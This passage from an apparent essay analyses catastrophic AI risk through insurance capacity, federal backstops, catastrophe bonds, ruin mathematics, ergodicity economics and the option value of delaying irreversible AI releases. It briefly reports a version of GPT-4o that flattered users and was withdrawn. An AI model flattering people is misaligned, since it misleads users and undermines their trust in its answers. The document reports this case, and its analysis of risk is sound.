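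Anthropic warned in its October 2026 prospectus, which Nolan quotes, that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company also doubted that insurers have the necessary expertise.

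Capacity is smaller than the money insurers hold. *Can insurers pay for the "big one"?* (Cummins, Doherty and Lo, 2002) defines it as the resources the industry can deliver after a loss of a given size. If two insurers have $50 billion each and a $60 billion loss falls entirely on one of them, only $50 billion reaches the victims. Capacity is greatest when every insurer holds a share of the whole industry's losses. Even then, American property and casualty insurers have only a little over $1 trillion of capital behind all their policies. An AI accident that did $15 trillion of damage would exceed that many times over, so the company's warning is arithmetically correct for harms of that size, though it is not evidence that such harms are likely.

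### Backstops and catastrophe bonds for AI

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI with layers like those of Price-Anderson. It takes its figures from a July 2026 report whose 37 authors include insurers and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would add a sum in the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses above that. The report also warns that the American terrorism programme works in practice as a subsidy and may have encouraged carelessness. Putting industry money first is meant to avoid this by making developers lose heavily before taxpayers pay anything.

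AI fits the nuclear model poorly in some respects. Regulators know where every reactor is, and an accident happens at one plant, but a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different industries and countries. Somebody would have to certify that those losses were one event, and vague wording can lead to expensive disputes. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether the attack counted as an act of war, with about $1.4 billion in claims at stake, until they settled in January 2024.

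The industry fund raises a harder problem because only a few companies develop frontier models, while about 95 reactors share the nuclear industry's layer of coverage. If five companies had to find $20 billion, each would owe $4 billion, perhaps when customers were abandoning AI and governments were ordering models offline. Collecting the money in advance would help, but it would tie up capital for an event that may never come.

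Catastrophe bonds collect the money in advance. Investors hand over a sum and earn extra interest for the risk. A separate company usually keeps the money in safe assets such as Treasury bills. If a defined disaster occurs, the money goes to the insured party. Otherwise the investors get it back. Hurricane bonds sell well because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, so even a cautious fund can hold a few. Proposals for AI catastrophe bonds would extend the method to AI accidents.

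Such bonds would have the cash set aside in advance, whereas the credit insurance of 2007 depended on an insurer that was likely to fail in the same crisis. But the extra interest would have to be high, because a serious AI accident would probably pull down the AI shares that many investors own. The bonds would also need a trigger that everyone could check quickly, such as a wind speed or a death toll. The World Bank's pandemic bonds of 2017 paid out about $196 million for poorer countries in 2020, after the outbreak had met a list of conditions, and critics complained that the money came late. The payout was also tiny compared with the economic damage of a pandemic.

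### Other reasons for missing cover

The pattern of AI exclusions does not fit well with the idea that insurers have tested AI risk and found it too large to pool. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, published a table of 14 AI risks across eight kinds of business policy, and about 80 percent of the combinations had no cover. Insurance for bodily injury from defective AI was still available, although the worst catastrophes would do their harm through physical injury. Many excluded risks were ordinary commercial ones that an insurer could pool if it knew how often they happened.

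Insurers mostly do not know how risky their customers' use of AI is. CSIS lists AI losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada, caused by its chatbot, to $1.5 billion for Anthropic. A survey by the Lloyd's Market Association found that underwriters' answers rested mostly on opinion, because they rarely collect data on how their customers use AI. Customers know more about their own risk than insurers do, so the riskiest businesses are the most eager to buy insurance. This gives insurers a reason to stay out of a market even when every loss in it is small and independent.

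Legal uncertainty also keeps insurers away. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, and courts are still deciding who is liable for an AI model's mistakes. Developers' contracts also shift much of the risk to their customers. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. An insurer following that case could reasonably exclude AI until it knew how courts would interpret its policies.

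Another explanation is a shortage of capital. In *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, the economist Kenneth Froot found that most insurers bought relatively little reinsurance against the largest natural disasters, although in theory they need it most for these events. Premiums were high compared with expected losses, especially after a catastrophe. Froot's preferred explanation was that capital markets supplied too little money. Customers' doubts about being paid can add to the shortage. According to *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015), when buyers know that everyone will claim at once, demand can fall as the price falls, and the absence of any market can be a stable outcome.

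The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They noted that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and expected a separate market to develop as it did for cyber risks. Several insurers began selling AI cover in 2025 and 2026, though with low limits. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS thinks AI cannot wait that long without government help. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the CSIS report and developed the system of licensed AI verifiers it recommends, but the report's critics also recognize the data problem it describes.

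The cyber market also shows that insurers can sell cover for a risk that is not poolable. Chen and Wang report tail exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, well inside the range where pooling fails, but insurers can still sell cyber cover because every policy has a limit. An insurer that promises at most $10 million per customer has a finite expected loss whatever the tail looks like, and the customer bears the rest. Evidence about the tail would have to come from the limits, and from whether insurers raise them as data accumulate and the law settles. If limits stayed low after 10 or 20 years of good records, that would be much stronger evidence that the risk cannot be pooled than the exclusions of 2026 are.

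### Losses that money cannot repair

Coverage limits also make insurance less effective at encouraging developers to be careful. In principle, higher premiums would discourage developers required to buy insurance from making dangerous releases. But an insurer with a $1 billion limit pays the same whether the damage is $2 billion or $2 trillion, so its premium reflects the chance of a loss above $1 billion but not how far above that the loss might go.

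The premium for insurance against extinction contains no information, because the insurer would never have to pay a claim. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, compensation would be worth a great deal to many survivors, provided the insurers and governments that owed it still functioned. But it could not help the dead or quickly replace a destroyed institution or ecosystem.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial way to hold developers liable for uninsurable risks. When a developer's carelessness causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. The developer would then pay while a court could still collect the money. This works only if smaller accidents come first and judges can estimate how much worse each one might have been.

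## Ruin and repeated bets

Ruin is a loss after which the holder cannot continue, so later gains cannot repair it. Insurance and liability law work only if both the payer and the recipient survive. Small chances of ruin build up over repeated bets, and people who find a good bet seldom stop at one. Even so, a small chance of ruin can look acceptable beside a large expected gain, especially to someone who plans to take the risk only once.

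### How small chances build up

If each bet carries an independent 1 percent chance of ruin, a bettor has a 98 percent chance of surviving two bets. The chance of surviving 100 bets is 0.99 to the 100th power, or 37 percent, and the chance of surviving 300 is 5 percent. Earlier winnings do not help, because a ruined bettor loses them too.

The total risk of ruin can stay low if the bettor becomes safer with practice. If the hazard, meaning the chance of ruin on the next bet, starts at 1 percent and halves each time, the hazards add up to no more than 2 percent, so the bettor can go on forever with a total risk of just under 2 percent.

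Write p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on for the hazard of each bet, given that the bettor has survived the earlier ones. The chance of surviving the whole series is

S = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

The probability S of surviving every bet can be above zero only if the probabilities of ruin on each bet, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …, have a finite sum. Each factor 1 − p is at most e^(−p), so S is at most e^(−sum), which is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite and no single bet makes ruin certain, S is above zero.

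Ruin can be certain in the long run even if the hazard falls with every bet. Suppose the hazards are 1 percent, then a half, a third and a quarter of 1 percent, and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so a bettor who never stops will eventually be ruined. But after a million such bets the chance of survival is still about 87 percent. A bettor who plans to stop needs to know only the sum of the hazards up to that point.

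### What a reserve can do

Mathematicians have studied ruin since the seventeenth century through the example of a gambler who bets a dollar at a time until the money runs out. Suppose the gambler starts with i dollars, wins each bet with probability p, loses with probability q, and plays for ever against a casino with unlimited funds. If p is one half or less, ruin is certain, even though the game is perfectly fair at one half. If p is more than one half,

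chance of ruin = (q/p)^i

With a 51 percent chance of winning each bet, a gambler who starts with $10 has a 67 percent chance of going broke, and one who starts with $100 has a 1.8 percent chance. The edge is the same, but the larger reserve usually lasts long enough for winnings to build up.

The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg and the mathematician Harald Cramér worked out the equivalent for an insurance company in the early twentieth century. The insurer starts with a reserve u and collects premiums steadily, while claims of random size X, averaging μ, arrive at random times. Its premiums exceed the expected claims by a fraction θ. The Cramér–Lundberg bound states that the chance ψ(u) of the reserve ever falling below zero is

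ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru)

where R is the positive number that satisfies 1 + (1 + θ)μR = E[e^(RX)], and E means the expected value. When claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, R is θ/((1 + θ)μ). An insurer with an average claim of $1 million and a 10 percent margin therefore has at most a 1.1 percent chance of ever being ruined if it starts with $50 million, and about 1 chance in 9,000 if it starts with $100 million.

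The bound holds only if very large claims are rare enough for R to exist. R does not exist for the power-law losses that insurers of nuclear plants and computer networks face. With a tail exponent of 1.5, the chance of ruin falls only with the square root of the reserve, so the insurer needs about 100 times the reserve to cut the risk tenfold. With an exponent of 1 or less, ruin is certain whatever the premium.

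Reserves also have to survive the loss. A common-factor loss that reduces everything to zero destroys the reserve too, so greater wealth alone does not make a society safer from extinction. A society can become safer only by spending some of its wealth on lowering the hazard, for example through better testing or the ability to stop a dangerous system. The insurer's profits protect it automatically, but the profits from AI would protect people from an AI catastrophe only if somebody spent them on lowering the hazard.

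### Can ruin enter a cost-benefit sum?

The best-known argument for treating ruin as a special case is in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014). Precautionary principles generally put the burden of proof on those who propose a risky action. The paper's version applies only where harm could be irreversible and spread through a whole system, and it forbids an action until scientists are nearly certain it is safe. It leaves other risks to cost-benefit analysis.

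Taleb and colleagues argue that somebody who accepts a tiny "one-off" chance of ruin and survives has the same reason to accept another, and will eventually be ruined. Using the example of a 1 in 10,000 risk, they conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". That conclusion is too strong, because somebody who takes the risk once and stops has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin. The chance of survival falls to one half only after about 6,900 such exposures, and ruin is inevitable only over an endless series of exposures whose risks sum to infinity.

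The other part of the argument applies even to a single exposure. Taleb and colleagues measure harm by adding up the destruction over time, so permanent destruction has an infinite total. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite gain can offset. On this view, it makes no difference whether the chance of ruin is 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion.

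Their examples show how much depends on the classification. They accept small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would stay local, but want severe limits on genetically modified crops, because the plants could spread and much of the world eats the same few varieties. Once a technology is classed as ruinous, its benefits no longer count, so misclassifying a safe technology could deprive people of all its benefits.

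They also argue that doubts about scientific models are a reason for more caution. If a model predicts an outcome five standard deviations from disaster, and its errors follow a bell curve, the chance of disaster is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the true uncertainty is twice as large, the margin is only 2.5 standard deviations and the chance is about 1 in 160. This is a good answer to people who dismiss a danger because the models are unreliable, provided that the expected outcome falls short of disaster.

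### Everyday risks and the risk of doing nothing

Critics of precaution often point out that people risk death whenever they cross a road. Taleb and colleagues reply that a pedestrian can look both ways, that one person's accident does not spread to everybody else, and that every human life ends anyway. The reply explains why a road accident is not a catastrophe for society. But death is ruin for the pedestrian, and sensible people accept a small chance of it to get to work.

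The remark about limited lifespans also weakens the claim that extinction is an infinite loss, because humanity may not last forever either. If other dangers give humanity a constant 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, its expected future is about 1,000 years. Losing that future would be an enormous but finite loss, so a cost-benefit analysis can include it, even if it dominates the total.

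If doing nothing also carries some chance of ruin, both options have an infinite expected loss, and comparing those losses cannot settle the choice. Taleb and colleagues compare the claim that the world needs genetically modified crops to prevent famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. The comparison works because a famine, however terrible, leaves survivors who can recover, but it does not apply to a choice between two dangers that could each end everything. They also warn that new interventions tend to create new risks and that removing the source of a threat is usually wiser. This is reasonable advice about pollution, but it does not help against an asteroid.

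Suppose that without a new technology, humanity faces a 0.1 percent chance of ruin every year. The technology carries a one-time 2 percent chance of ruin but afterwards cuts the yearly chance to 0.01 percent. Over ten years, the chance of survival is 99 percent without the technology and 98 percent with it. The two options are level after about 22 years. Over 1,000 years, the chance of survival is 37 percent without the technology and 89 percent with it.

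Someone who cared only about avoiding ruin would therefore accept this gamble if they looked far enough ahead. The case for AI as a protection against other dangers has the same form. The ruin argument does not refute that case, but it shows what we need to know to judge it: the one-time risk, the yearly hazard before and after, and whether there is a safer way to get the same protection. Comparing the total chance of ruin under each option also avoids having to treat ruin as an infinite loss.

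### The average player and the typical player

The physicist Ole Peters has a different objection to judging repeated bets by their expected gain, which applies even when no single bet can ruin anyone. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, illustrate it with a series of coin tosses. A player stakes everything on each toss. Heads raises the player's wealth by 50 percent, and tails cuts it by 40 percent. The expected gain is 5 percent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05.

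If four players each start with $100 and play two rounds, on average one gets two heads, one heads then tails, one tails then heads, and one two tails. They end with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, or 5 percent growth per round, but three of the four have lost money. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over a long game, heads and tails come up about equally often, so a single player loses about 10 percent every two rounds, or 5.1 percent a round.

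After 100 rounds, the average wealth in a very large crowd of players is $13,150, but the typical player has 52 cents. About 1 player in 7 is ahead. Roughly 90 percent of the crowd's wealth belongs to the 1 in 1,100 players who threw at least 66 heads.

Physicists call a quantity ergodic when its average over many parallel cases equals its average over time in a single case. Wealth in this game is not ergodic, because the average across many players (the ensemble average) grows by 5 percent a round while a single player's long-run growth rate (the time average) is negative. Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, argued that the ensemble average is meaningful only when the members of the ensemble eventually share their resources or when it happens to equal the time average.

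Players can reduce or reverse their losses by sharing. If two players each toss a separate coin, then pool their money and split it equally after every round, their loss shrinks to 0.2 percent a round. Three players who share gain 1.6 percent a round, and ten gain about 4 percent. This is diversification again, and it moves each player's growth toward the crowd's average. If all ten bet on the same toss, they each lose 5.1 percent a round however often they share.

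Wand, Kamps and Skjold (2024), in *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network*, simulated a similar effect with 4,096 agents on a grid who could buy insurance from their neighbours. Each gamble either took 60 percent of an agent's wealth or added 140 percent, with equal probability. Insurance benefited every agent over time, although lasting clusters of rich and poor neighbours formed. The agents' gambles were separate, like the coins in the sharing example.

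### Staking part of a fortune

A player without partners can stake less. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, showed how to choose the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If the player stakes a fraction f of their wealth on each toss, heads multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f. The long-run growth rate is the average of the logarithms:

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f)

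Long-run growth is largest when 0.5/(1 + 0.5f) equals 0.4/(1 − 0.4f), where f is the fraction of wealth staked. This gives f = 0.25. A player who stakes a quarter of their wealth multiplies it by 1.125 on heads and 0.9 on tails. One head and one tail together multiply it by 1.0125, which is growth of about 0.6 percent a round.

| Share of wealth staked | Growth of the average per round | Long-run growth per round for one player | Typical result after 100 rounds, from $100 |
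|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.5% | +0.4% | $149 |
| 25% | +1.25% | +0.6% | $186 |
| 50% | +2.5% | 0 | $100 |
| 75% | +3.75% | −1.9% | $15 |
| 100% | +5% | −5.1% | $0.52 |

A larger stake always raises the expected gain, but raising the stake beyond a quarter of the player's wealth lowers the typical player's growth, and a stake above half makes the typical player poorer.

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a player who stakes everything on a bet with any chance of total loss has an expected log wealth of minus infinity, whatever the possible winnings. Consider a bet that doubles the stake 99 times in 100 and loses all of it otherwise. Under Kelly's rule, the player stakes 98 percent of their wealth each round, and it grows by about 89 percent a round. A player who stakes everything has a 37 percent chance of lasting 100 rounds and is sure to go broke eventually.

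The 2 percent kept back prevents total loss only if it is safe when the bet loses. A gambler can keep it in a bank account. Humanity has no reserve that would survive a catastrophe that strikes everything, so for that part of the risk its stake is always 100 percent, whatever the size of the project that causes it.

### The case against maximizing growth

Economists knew about Kelly's rule long before Peters wrote about it, and some of the most prominent rejected it as a general guide. Paul Samuelson, who had earlier analysed the lunchtime coin bet, attacked it in several papers in the 1970s. He accepted that over a long enough game, a player who maximizes growth will almost surely end up richer than one who follows a substantially different strategy. But he objected that this does not make it the right strategy for everyone, because the argument leaves out how much richer the other player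 is in the rare cases where that player comes out ahead.

In Peters's game, someone who values every dollar equally should stake everything, because the average after 100 rounds is $13,150 for a full stake and $346 for a quarter stake. A player who badly needs the $100 might want to stake much less than a quarter. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they differ in how they weigh a small chance of a fortune against a large chance of poverty. The long-run growth rate doesn't determine how they should weigh it.

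Peters (2011) describes another of Samuelson's objections, that the time argument assumes an infinitely long game. Peters replies that real games can at least be long, whereas the ensemble average assumes infinitely many parallel universes and there is only one. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, answer that expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under risk, needs no parallel universes. Whenever people decide under uncertainty, they imagine outcomes that may never happen, and the theory applies equally well to a choice that one person makes once.

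They also give an example in which maximizing growth leads to an absurd choice. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. Under process A, wealth shrinks to a thousandth every round, so the person is certain to end with practically nothing. Under process B, wealth grows tenfold each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is multiplied by 10^-200,000. More than 99.9 percent of the time, process B leaves the person with $10 million, but its average growth rate is lower than A's because the logarithm of that tiny multiplier is so negative.

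The numbers are artificial, and a supporter of Peters could say that three rounds are far too few for a time average to be meaningful. But a supporter who says this gives up the claim for short games. The example also applies to the argument from infinite costs, because anyone who scores ruin as infinitely bad, whether through a logarithm or an endless future, must prefer certain poverty to a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin.

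Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the growth rule with expected utility for an investor who divides money between a risky fund and a safe one. Let μ be the fund's expected return, r the safe return, σ the fund's volatility and γ a number for how strongly the investor dislikes risk. Under a common form of expected utility, the share to put in the risky fund is

θ = (μ − r)/(γσ²)

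The growth rule gives the same formula with γ fixed at 1. If the fund is expected to earn 5 points more than the safe return, with a volatility of 20 percent, someone who maximizes growth should put 125 percent of their wealth in it, borrowing the extra 25 percent. An investor with γ = 3 would put in 42 percent. So the growth rule is not especially cautious about ordinary market risk, and a trustee who applied it to the elderly widow's trust would probably have to defend the decision in court.

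Toda notes that Robert Merton and Samuelson had already written in 1974 that the law of large numbers "tempted various writers" to replace people's preferences with the growth rule. He also objects that Peters's theory had not addressed how a person should spend and save their earnings through youth, middle age and retirement, a problem that economics students learn to solve. He concludes that the theory makes too few testable predictions to count as science. Ford and Kay (2023) are milder in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, concluding that the theory is traditional growth maximization with a new metaphysical justification.

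### Experiments with two kinds of bet

The theory clearly predicts that people who want their wealth to grow should become more cautious when they move from additive to multiplicative bets, with γ rising from 0 to 1. This is because long-run growth is fastest when people maximize expected dollars if bets add or subtract fixed sums, and the expected logarithm of wealth if bets multiply it. In the version of expected utility theory that experimenters have tested against this theory, each person's attitude to risk is the same for both kinds of bet.

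Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested this on 18 people in Copenhagen. Each received about $155 at the start of each of two days. On one day, abstract images added or subtracted fixed sums, and on the other they multiplied the person's wealth by factors from about one half to about two. After learning what the images did, participants made 312 choices a day between gambles, each a pair of images. They did not see the results, and the researchers applied ten randomly chosen outcomes to their money at the end. Every participant was more cautious on the multiplicative day, and the average shift in γ was 1.001.

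The raw choices support the theory less clearly. In a preprint with the same title, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019) reported that people maximizing dollars and people maximizing the logarithm would have chosen differently in only 25 of the 312 choices. On the multiplicative day, participants made the logarithmic choice, which the theory predicts, in 72 percent of those cases. On the additive day, the theory predicts that they would favour the choice with more expected dollars, but they split almost evenly.

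Doctor and colleagues dispute the interpretation. The researchers analysed each choice as if it alone determined the participant's payout, but the payout was a final sum that depended on ten choices participants could not predict. The multiplicative results were also harder to work out. People generally avoid gambles whose odds they cannot judge, which could explain the extra caution without any change in attitude to risk. Doctor and colleagues add that economists have known for decades that people violate expected utility theory, so another violation would not show that Peters is right.

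A larger experiment addresses some of these points. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, published their plan in advance and analysed 58 participants, who could always see their wealth and whose choices changed it immediately. All 58 were more cautious under multiplicative bets, and the group estimate of γ was 0.10 for additive bets and 1.06 for multiplicative ones. Peters is an author, as is Oliver Hulme, who also worked on the first experiment, so a replication by an independent team would be stronger evidence. Skjold and colleagues note that in a study by Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, the shift appeared only when people had to decide quickly.

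These results count against Toda's charge that the theory cannot be tested. In the laboratory, people adjusted their caution to the kind of bet at roughly the rate Peters predicted, though those who were more cautious than others with one kind of bet tended to be so with the other too. The results do not show that people ought to maximize growth. They also provide little evidence about ruin, because participants in the larger study could not lose their own money, and the researchers used controls to keep in-game wealth from becoming too low or too high.

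### What remains of the argument for a single decision

Both sides accept that when a coin bet is repeated, the average across many players can rise while nearly every player loses. Anyone who quotes that average to someone who will live through only one sequence of bets should also tell them this. The two sides disagree about whether long-run growth should be the goal, and the critics have the better case, because growth is only one of several reasonable aims.

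A decision made only once has no time average. Peters doubts that such decisions exist, since the consequences of any choice unfold over time, and asks, "Does the individual making the decision die immediately after the event?" His doubt is reasonable for most choices, where the answer is no, but for a ruinous outcome the answer is yes. The case against a one-time risk of ruin must therefore rest on the probability of ruin and on everything the loss would remove, including later opportunities, rather than on ergodicity.

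### Are AI releases one bet or a series?

Repetition matters for AI because several developers are each releasing one model after another. Suppose five developers each release four frontier models a year for ten years, and each of the 200 releases adds a 0.1 percent chance of worldwide catastrophe. The total risk is 18 percent, but a board that looked only at its next release would see 0.1 percent every time.

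Trust law now judges an investment as part of the whole portfolio rather than in isolation, and for ordinary risks this usually makes a single risky holding look better. But when each release in a series could be ruinous, the portfolio test makes a single release look worse, because the strategy as a whole carries the sum of the hazards.

The total risk depends on what the releases have in common. Even if experts agree that the next release has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk over 100 releases could vary widely.

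| Source of the 1 percent | Total risk over 100 releases |
|---|---|
| Each release carries its own unrelated danger | 63% |
| An even chance that the technology is safe, and otherwise a 2% danger in each release | 43% |
| One unknown fact decides the matter, and the first release reveals it | 1% |

In the last row, the releases amount to a single bet, so a developer who survives the first faces no risk from the rest. In the middle row, survival is evidence that the technology is safe, but not proof. After 100 harmless releases, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls from 50 percent to about 12 percent, and the hazard of the next release falls from 1 percent to 0.23 percent. Taleb and colleagues compare reasoning from past survival to a player of Russian roulette who thinks the gun is safe because it has not yet fired. Their criticism is right for a short record, but they accept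 that a very long one is evidence of safety.

AI models also change from one release to the next, which makes the record less useful. If the first release has a hazard of 0.01 percent and each new model is twice as dangerous as the last, the total risk over ten releases is about 10 percent, and about half of it comes from the tenth. Nine harmless releases would give the developer little evidence about the tenth. If developers learn to halve the hazard each time, nearly all the risk is in the first few releases, and stopping later would avoid little of it.

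Releases form a series whose risks have partly shared causes, so the sum should use each release's conditional hazard, meaning the danger it adds given that the earlier ones did no harm. Developers who want to defend a release as a small one-time risk need to estimate its conditional hazard, say how many more releases they plan, and explain why the hazard will fall fast enough to keep the sum small.

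## Bets that cannot be undone

The prudent investor rule assumes that a trustee can sell a holding that no longer suits the trust. According to the official comments in the Maine Legislature's bill, the duty to dispose of unsuitable assets covers investments that were proper when the trustee bought them and became improper later. The 1959 Restatement ordinarily allowed a year for the sale, but the 1992 version dropped that guideline because a reasonable time depends on the asset and the trust. Because the trustee has to monitor the holdings and can sell them, a mistake usually costs the trust only what the holding loses before someone notices.

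If an AI model release goes badly, the developer can cancel the next one. Whether it can also withdraw the released model depends on how it made the model available.

### The value of waiting

Economists began to study irreversible choices in the 1970s, in debates about whether to build on wilderness. An agency that leaves a valley alone this year can still build a dam there next year, but an agency that builds the dam can't restore the valley. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that if the agency may learn more about the valley's worth, it should count the lost choice against building. It should then generally build less than it would if it simply compared expected benefits, even if it is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

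Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, and from next year on its price will be either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth $600 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773 in today's money. The factory passes an ordinary cost-benefit test today, but the company does better by waiting.

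The same arithmetic applies to an AI system. Suppose a system yields benefits of 10 in its first year and 100 afterwards if it is safe, and there is a 5 percent chance that deploying it causes a loss of 1,000. Ignoring interest, the developer has three choices:

| Choice | If the system is safe (95%) | If it is dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 110 | −1,000 | 54.5 |
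| Wait a year, learn whether it is safe, and deploy only if it is | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, and deploy | 100 | −1,000 | 45 |

By waiting, the developer loses an average of 9.5 in first-year benefits. Learning whether the system is safe saves 50 on average, because the developer avoids the 5 percent chance of losing 1,000. A developer that waits and learns nothing loses the 9.5 and runs the same risk a year later.

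The OECD defines quasi-option value, Arrow and Fisher's term, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example it is 50, the difference between the value of waiting with learning and waiting without it. Dixit and Pindyck's option value, the advantage of being able to wait over having to deploy now or never, is 40.5. The two differ here because only the second subtracts the benefits lost during the wait. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two concepts are related.

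An imperfect test can still justify waiting. If it catches a fraction s of dangerous systems and never rejects a safe one, waiting is worth 45 + 50s, which is better than deploying now if s is above 19 percent. The developer can also spend the year making the system safer. If that work cuts the chance of a loss from 5 percent to 2 percent, waiting is worth 78, even if nobody can yet tell a safe system from a dangerous one. But if the chance of a loss is already below about 1 percent, even a perfect test doesn't justify waiting a year.

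The example also assumes that the developer cannot limit the loss after deployment. If it could notice trouble early and withdraw the system, holding the loss to 100, deploying now would be worth 99.5, slightly more than waiting to learn. Deploying now is the better choice as long as the loss stays below 190.

### How far a release can be reversed

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and customers use it over the internet. The developer can restrict it or switch it off within hours or days, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that releases which fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". Reversing a release is practical only for hosted models, and even then it doesn't take back instructions the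 model has already given to someone who wants to make a pathogen. If thieves copy the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, the developer can no longer switch it off everywhere.

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and modify the models. A developer can stop distributing the weights, but existing copies keep working, and users can retrain a copy to remove its safety training. Many users value this permanence because no company can take the model away. As with the dam, a developer that waits can still publish later, but it can't recall the weights once they are public. Withholding weights is worth less when equally capable ones are already public, because it then prevents little.

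Society's dependence on a system is harder to see, because nobody decides on it at any one moment. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if it becomes clear that they harm learning. OpenAI met a mild form of this problem in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users objected that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

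A hospital that has dismissed the staff who used to do a task can't simply return to the old method. In the worked example, if dependence raised the loss on withdrawal from 100 to 400, deploying now would be worth 84.5, and waiting would again be better. A release that was easy to reverse in its first month may therefore cause large losses if it is reversed after five years, even though the developer is technically just as able to switch it off.

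### Adoption when time brings knowledge

Acemoglu and Lensman, economists at MIT, modelled how quickly a society should adopt a technology like AI. In their model, each of an economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors can switch back and others can't. A planner decides when each sector switches and tries to maximize expected output minus damage, giving less weight to later years.

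The planner adopts the technology in a sector once

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × (total loss if the sector cannot switch back)

Here μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In their numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average (so λ is 5 percent), and half of the sectors using the technology could not leave it. The product of the three is 0.5 percent a year. The damage continues forever and grows with the technology. For a sector where the damage is twice the yearly output, the total loss is about 121 years' output at the start, if the new technology improves 0.6 points a year faster than the old one. The expected loss from adopting a year early is then about 61 percent of a year's output, so the planner waits.

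Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none is coming. The chance that one is coming falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 such years and 3 percent after 40. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new technology improves 1.8 points faster than the old one.

In the model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly when its damage exceeds its output. One reason is that the model ties damage to capability, so faster improvement also means faster-growing harm. The other is that with rapid growth most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of them. In sectors where damage is smaller, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

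Companies in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes can correct this, but a single tax rate for all sectors can't change which sectors adopt first. That matters if the most dangerous uses are profitable, as disinformation might be for a social media platform. The paper therefore suggests keeping the technology out of the most harmful sectors until the risk of disaster has fallen enough.

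The figures of 40 and 60 years are only illustrations, and the paper acknowledges that their inputs are hugely uncertain. The damage in the example is one to five times a sector's output, which is severe but far from extinction. The paper also assumes that the planner learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, and a different assumption can reverse the advice.

### Harms that appear only in use

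Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumed instead that regulators learn about harm by watching people use AI. In this two-period model, wider use in the first period makes regulators more likely to discover any harm before the second.

Suppose full adoption of AI brings benefits of 10 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 100 in each period. A regulator who could never learn whether AI is harmful would adopt it only if the chance of harm were below 10 percent. Now suppose the chance is 15 percent, but one period of full use shows whether AI is harmful, and the regulator can then withdraw it. The first period loses 5 on average. In the second, the regulator continues only in the 85 percent of cases where AI proved harmless, for an average gain of 8.5. The total is 3.5, so adopting AI is worthwhile, partly for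 what the regulator learns. If adoption were irreversible, the damage would continue in the other 15 percent of cases, the total would be −10, and the regulator should refuse.

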